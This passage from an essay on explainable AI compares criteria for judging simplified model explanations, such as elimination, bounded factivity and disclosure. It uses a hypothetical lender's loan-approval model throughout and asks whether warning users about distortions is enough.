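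Agreement between explanations may not even be necessary. Ben's approval has two minimal explanations, one with debt and one with tenure, and both pass elimination even though they disagree. Five methods could also agree on leaving out tenure for the applicant with a debt of 20 and three years in the job, and all fail elimination. In both cases, elimination is a better guide than agreement when an analyst can run the model. Schuster and Boge hold that methods that share a goal and still disagree can't be trusted, while in multiple-models idealization some disagreement is an acceptable result of using models with different strengths.

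Meske and colleagues accept a coarser restatement of the model if it preserves "the decision-relevant structure" and signals that it is an approximation. They reject any explanation that asserts reasons the model doesn't support, however plausible those reasons sound, and they want less simplification as the stakes rise. This is close to common sense, but they don't define decision-relevant structure. The surrogate without tenure shows why that matters, because it preserves the structure for 80 applicants and loses it for 20. Elimination could supply a definition by counting a fact as relevant if changing it would change the decision.

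Under this approach, domain experts and the organization that uses the system decide which facts an explanation must always mention. That may work in a hospital, but it is less reassuring for Mia, the 22-year-old whose lender told her to clear her debt without mentioning that it penalizes applicants under 25. The lender would help decide whether an explanation must mention age. Sullivan would also accept the lender's letter, as long as the lender made clear that it was only advice.

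Oh's criterion, "bounded factivity", allows an explanation to depart from the truth within limits that its users explicitly acknowledge. Users should know where and how it departs, state the conditions under which it holds, and test what it predicts. In the main example, Klein and colleagues trained models to recognize type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Explanations of the models highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured the distances and found islets were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

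That finding about diabetes is useful, but it confirms a claim about tissue, not about the model. The explanations could have led to the same finding even if they had misdescribed the model badly. Oh's criterion and Sullivan's rules can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation, because they compare it with different things. Oh also acknowledges that bounded factivity doesn't yet have measurable criteria. An analyst could supply some for the lender's surrogate by reporting that elimination holds for everyone except people with enough income and high debt.

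None of these criteria measures whether an explanation helps the people who use it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures this as the difference between how accurately people make decisions with the explanation and without it. If loan officers catch 70% of bad decisions alone and 78% with an explanation, the explanation raises their detection rate by 8 percentage points. But the highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which secretly signal whether an answer is right, would also score well on this measure. It can show that an explanation helps, but we need one of the other tests to show that the help comes from the explanation's information about the model.

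### Is it enough to tell people about a distortion?

Most of these proposals require some form of disclosure. For Sullivan, the last part of the framework succeeds only if users recognize the explanation's limited scope. Meske and colleagues want approximations to be signalled, and Oh wants departures from the truth to be acknowledged.

An explanation doesn't always need a warning that it is simplified. "You were refused because your income is below 40" is true of the applicant with an income of 30, and no change in debt or tenure would have helped. A warning that the letter omits debt and tenure would only make the applicant wonder whether those facts mattered. Readers need a warning when an explanation says something false, or omits something that could have changed the outcome, and they have no other way to find out.

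Even then, disclosure often isn't enough, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment showed. Meske and colleagues call technical safeguards "necessary but not sufficient" because people can trust an easily understood explanation too much even if it is accurate. They cite a 2026 study by Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes in which certainty figures could help people spot an AI's errors, but combining the figures with a verbal explanation increased blind trust. Disclaimers also help only if people read them. When Meske and colleagues interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care, they noted that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence.

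What the disclosure tells the reader matters most. The lender could add any of these sentences to its letter to the applicant with a debt of 20 and three years in the job, after "Your debt is above 10":

| Added sentence | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|
| "This explanation is simplified." | Almost nothing |
| "For people with enough income but debts above 10, it predicts the wrong decision 8 times in 20." | Ask what else matters |
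| "After five years in your job, your debt won't count against you." | Wait two years and apply again |

The last sentence works because it adds tenure back to the explanation. Such a specific disclosure corrects the simplification, and a lender that can write it could have included tenure from the start.

With a large network, the analyst may not know what the explanation is missing. They can still write the second sentence, because they only need to compare the explanation with the model separately for people in different situations. That sentence gives the applicant a reason to ask for a fuller explanation, and it shows someone with a debt of 5 that the problem doesn't affect them.
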